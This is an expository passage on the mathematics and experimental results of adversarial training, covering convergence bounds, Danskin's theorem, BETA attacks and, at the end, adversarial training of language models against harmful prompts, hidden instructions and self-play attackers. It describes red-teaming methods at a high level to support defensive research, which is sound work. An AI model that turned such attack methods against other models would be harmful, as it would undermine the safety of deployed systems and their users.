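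To state this, they need a measure of how close a point is to a stationary point of $\varphi$. The slope of $\varphi$ does not work, because $\varphi$ can have kinks. Take the score $x\delta$ with $-1\le\delta\le1$, whose value function is $|x|$. Its slope is 1 for every positive $x$, even extremely close to the minimum at 0. Jin and colleagues instead use the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of $\varphi$:

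$$\varphi_\lambda(x)=\min_{x'}\ \Big\{\varphi(x')+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|x'-x\|^2\Big\}.$$

The envelope's value at $x$ is the minimum over $x'$ of $\varphi(x')$ plus a penalty for the distance between $x'$ and $x$. For $\varphi(x)=|x|$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the envelope is $x^2$ when $|x|\le\tfrac12$ and $|x|-\tfrac14$ beyond that. Its slope near the minimum is $2x$, which shrinks to zero as it should. In general, if the envelope has slope $g$ at $x$, then some point at distance $\lambda\|g\|$ from $x$ has a subgradient of $\varphi$ (a slope, generalised to kinks) no larger than $\|g\|$.

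Let $\ell$ limit how fast the gradient of $f$ can change, let $G$ limit its size, and set $\lambda=1/(2\ell)$. With step size $\eta=a/\sqrt{T+1}$ for some constant $a>0$, the returned point $\bar x$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\varphi_\lambda(\bar x)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2\,(\Delta+\ell G^2a^2)}{a\sqrt{T+1}}+4\ell\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the envelope at the start and the minimum of $\varphi$.

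The two terms come from tracking the envelope. One step lowers it by at least

$$\frac\eta2\|\nabla\varphi_\lambda(x_t)\|^2-2\eta\ell\varepsilon-\eta^2\ell G^2.$$

The method's progress is proportional to the squared slope, minus losses from the imperfect search and the finite step size. Since the envelope cannot fall below the minimum of $\varphi$, summing over all steps bounds the average squared slope. Longer training shrinks the first term of this bound, but slowly, because halving that term's contribution to the slope takes 16 times as many steps. It does not shrink the second term, which comes from the search error. Once the slope is down to about $2\sqrt{\ell\varepsilon}$, this error can cancel all further progress, and halving that limit requires a search four times as accurate.

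In adversarial training, $\varepsilon$ is an average over images. If the search misses an attack on one image in a hundred, and that attack would have raised the image's loss by 5, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.05. The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ is known and is measured against the best perturbation anywhere in the allowed set. PGD can't provide this number because it can't distinguish a local maximum from a global one. The theorem also assumes a smooth score and exact gradients, but a network with kinks doesn't have a smooth score, and training on small batches gives only estimates of the gradients.

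The guarantee concerns $\varphi$ and does not imply that $(\bar x,y)$ is near a local minimax point for any $y$. In the cosine example, this method with a perfect search would reach the best $x$, where no local minimax point exists. The guarantee also does not imply that $\bar x$ is near a minimum.

A small slope also does not mean a low loss. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD learned to predict the same class for every image, while larger networks reached lower adversarial losses under the same attack. A developer therefore has to check the loss under attack as well as whether training has settled.

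### Attacks that the training missed

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked each trained network in several ways. The table shows the percentage of test images that three of these networks classified correctly at the end of training. The number after an attack's name is its number of steps. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and BETA is the attack that Robey and colleagues propose, described below.

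| Attack on the finished classifier | Trained against FGSM | Trained against PGD-10 | Trained against BETA-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.43 | 83.21 | 85.30 |
| FGSM | 94.22 | 47.39 | 51.11 |
| PGD-10 | 1.49 | 39.90 | 45.39 |
| PGD-40 | 1.62 | 39.45 | 45.00 |
| BETA-10 | 0.04 | 40.21 | 44.36 |
| APGD | 0.00 | 42.62 | 44.12 |

The classifier trained against FGSM looks extremely robust to FGSM but has almost no robustness to stronger attacks. Its accuracy is higher on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which is a warning sign. Mądry and colleagues saw the same kind of overfitting and explained that a one-step attack produces a very limited set of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognise. When the perturbations are limited to a smaller size, the loss is closer to linear, and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

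Monitoring accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, would not have revealed the failure. Robey and colleagues also report results for an earlier checkpoint, which they chose by its performance on held-out data. At that checkpoint, the FGSM-trained classifier scored 94.26% against FGSM and 42.64% against PGD-10. By the end of training, its accuracy against FGSM had barely changed, but its accuracy against PGD-10 had fallen to 1.49%.

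These figures do not show whether the FGSM perturbations were local maxima. Continuing the search from the same perturbations would test this. If the loss rises steadily, the training had not found a local maximum, and the point fails the definition of a local minimax point. If only new random starts find a higher loss, the point may be a local minimax point, but the classifier is still vulnerable.

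Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier scored 93.2% against 40 PGD steps from one random start. Its accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps from one start, 90.4% with 20 starts of 40 steps, and 89.3% with 20 starts of 100 steps. The extra starts lowered accuracy more than the extra steps did, so for some images the search from one start had found a perturbation that was not the worst. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against 20.

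Every such figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. A nominally stronger attack may do worse on a particular network, as APGD did on the PGD-trained one above, so the lowest figure is the one to use. The standard tool, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with several restarts.

### When several perturbations tie

The weight update uses the gradient at one perturbation and treats it as the gradient of $\varphi$. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in the 1960s. If $Y$ is compact and $\nabla_xf$ is continuous, the rate at which $\varphi$ changes when $x$ moves in direction $d$ is

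$$\max_{y^*\in Y^*(x)}\ d^{\top}\nabla_xf(x,y^*),$$

where $Y^*(x)$ is the set of all best replies to $x$. With a single best reply, this makes $\nabla_xf(x,y^*)$ the gradient of $\varphi$. With several, a move helps only if it lowers the score for all of them.

Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger corollary, that the negative gradient at any one best reply is a descent direction for $\varphi$ whenever it is nonzero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. A simple counterexample is $|x|$, which is the maximum of $\delta x$ over $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. At $x=0$ every such $\delta$ is a best reply, and the negative gradient for $\delta=1$ points left, but moving left raises $|x|$.

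The same thing can happen away from a minimum. Suppose two perturbations of an image give losses of $2\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $-\theta_1+\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights. At $\theta=(0,0)$ both losses are 0. A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the first loss leads to $(-2\eta,-\eta)$, where the second loss is $\eta$, so the worst-case loss has risen. A smaller learning rate would make the rise smaller but would not prevent it. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone would have reduced both losses.

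Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method from Latorre and colleagues, looks for such a direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it computes the gradients at several perturbations and finds the best weighted combination of them. In the example, weights of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ combine the gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ into $(0,1)$, so the step lowers only $\theta_2$.

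Near-ties seem to be common in practice. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher showed that PGD runs from different starts end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. Exact ties occur only at special weights, but minimising the worst-case loss tends to push the weights towards them, because lowering the highest loss eventually brings it level with the next highest.

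Ordinary training can nevertheless succeed, because successive steps use different perturbations. In the example, the second perturbation is the only worst one after the first step, so the next two steps use its gradient and lead to $(-\eta,-2\eta)$ and then $(0,-3\eta)$, where both losses are $-3\eta$. Over the three steps, training used the first perturbation once and the second twice, the same proportions as in the best combination. More generally, Jin and colleagues' theorem allows any near-best reply at each step and does not require every step to lower $\varphi$. But training succeeds in this way only if the search finds the new worst perturbation each time.

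In the experiments, the mistake in the corollary has limited practical consequences. Mądry and colleagues had already noted that ReLU units and imperfect searches violate the theorem's assumptions, but they still observed a steady fall in adversarial loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports good robustness despite the same gap, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. On the more usual networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD did better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher, a co-author of the criticism, says in his lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

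How far each player moves can matter more. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training may never converge if each player in turn moves all the way to its best response, even for a linear classifier in a game that has a unique and robust Nash equilibrium. Training the classifier to its optimum on one fixed set of perturbations lets it respond to the attack, when the attack is supposed to respond to the classifier. Small weight updates with a fresh attack before each one avoid this particular problem.

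### Attacking the loss or the error

Robey and colleagues instead criticise adversarial training for using cross-entropy as the objective for both players. Developers want few misclassified images, but the number of errors jumps as the weights change and has no useful gradient, so cross-entropy is used in its place. This is sound for the min-player because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error. But it is unsound for the max-player, which can raise the upper bound without causing any errors.

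Suppose there are four classes and the first is correct. One perturbation makes the classifier give them probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0. Another gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first perturbation causes an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, against 1.35 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the second and miss the error.

Their remedy, BETA, gives the attacker its own objective. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that maximises that class's output minus the correct class's, and then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. A positive difference means the classifier makes an error. If the search were perfect and the largest difference were negative, no allowed perturbation could cause an error. Training then updates the classifier's weights to lower the cross-entropy on the image with the chosen perturbation.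 With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image instead of one.

As in a GAN with the non-saturating loss, the two players no longer optimise the same loss, so the local minimax definition does not apply as it stands. Danskin's theorem no longer justifies the weight update either, because the perturbation does not maximise the loss that the classifier minimises. An exact gradient would include a term for how the perturbation changes with the weights. That term is zero when every pixel is firmly at its limit, because small changes to the weights then do not move the perturbation.

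The evidence for BETA is strongest late in training. Classifiers trained against PGD often lose robustness on test images after the learning rate drops, a problem known as robust overfitting. The accuracy of the PGD-trained network in the table above against PGD-10 fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at the end of training, while that of the BETA-trained network fell from 45.67% to 45.39%. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy.

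At the best checkpoints, however, the two methods perform almost equally. Against APGD, the PGD-trained network scored 44.36% and the BETA-trained one 44.32%. A developer who stops training early gains little from changing the attacker's objective, at least on this network and dataset. Mądry and colleagues also tested an attack that uses Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's margin-based loss. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, 30 steps of it left 46.8% accuracy, slightly more than 20 steps of ordinary PGD. The four-class example shows a real flaw in cross-entropy, but that flaw may matter little on typical images.

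BETA has a clearer advantage as a test. On nine leading CIFAR-10 classifiers, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, which used 100 iterations and five restarts. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora propose a similar formulation, in which the attacker maximises a lower bound on the error. They prove that the attacker's search converges for two-layer networks.

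### Language models

Adversarial training of language models starts from the same min-max formula, with a harmful or misleading prompt in place of the perturbed image. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner problem as a hard combinatorial one, because text is made of discrete tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes.

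The local definition is also uninformative for discrete text. A prompt has no other prompts arbitrarily close to it, so every prompt is trivially a local maximum and the max-player cannot respond with a small change. A local minimax point is then just a local minimum of the loss on a fixed set of prompts, with no guarantee against a prompt that differs by one token.

One way around this is to attack the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Gradient steps work on embeddings as they do on pixels, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the approach as much more efficient than searching over text. It also describes MixAT, which adds some text attacks and has a similar running time. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model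 theoretically and finds that allowing larger embedding perturbations lowers an upper bound on the model's risk from attacks on its input.

But the max-player then has options that a real attacker, who can only supply text, lacks. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of training with embedding attacks to defend Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against instructions hidden in its input. In one version, raising the number of search steps from five to ten cut the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%. It also cut accuracy on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro from 45.2% to 25.9%, and on grade-school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 69.7%. None of the six did better than training on a fixed set of text attacks, which gave an attack success rate of 1.8%. A stronger inner search can therefore make a model worse when it searches attacks that a real attacker could not make.

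Other work trains an attacking model together with the defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every attacker prompt safely, according to a reward model. The trained models were more robust on 14 safety benchmarks than models trained on fixed attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses self-play, with opposite rewards for the two roles. When both roles share weights, no update can change one player while keeping the other fixed, so the local minimax definition does not apply to those weights.

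*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) keeps the two models separate and argues that their goals are not exact opposites, so the game is not zero-sum. *MAGIC* (2026) makes the game sequential. Its guarantee covers every response the defender might give at equilibrium, whereas, according to the paper, the simultaneous game's guarantee covers only the average response. In each exchange the attacker prompts first and the defender replies. But attackers can adapt to a released model, so the defender moves first, as adversarial training assumes. These guarantees apply to a trained model only if training has reached the equilibrium.

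*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tests whether it helps to train both players. Its follower learns to produce responses that make an ensemble disagree, while its leader learns to produce responses that resist this. Under the more lenient scoring, followers trained against a learning leader satisfied all the instructions in 35.12% of 541 test prompts, compared with 28.28% for followers trained against a fixed leader. This is evidence that an adapting opponent improves training, but we cannot tell from a benchmark score whether the pair reached a local solution of the game.
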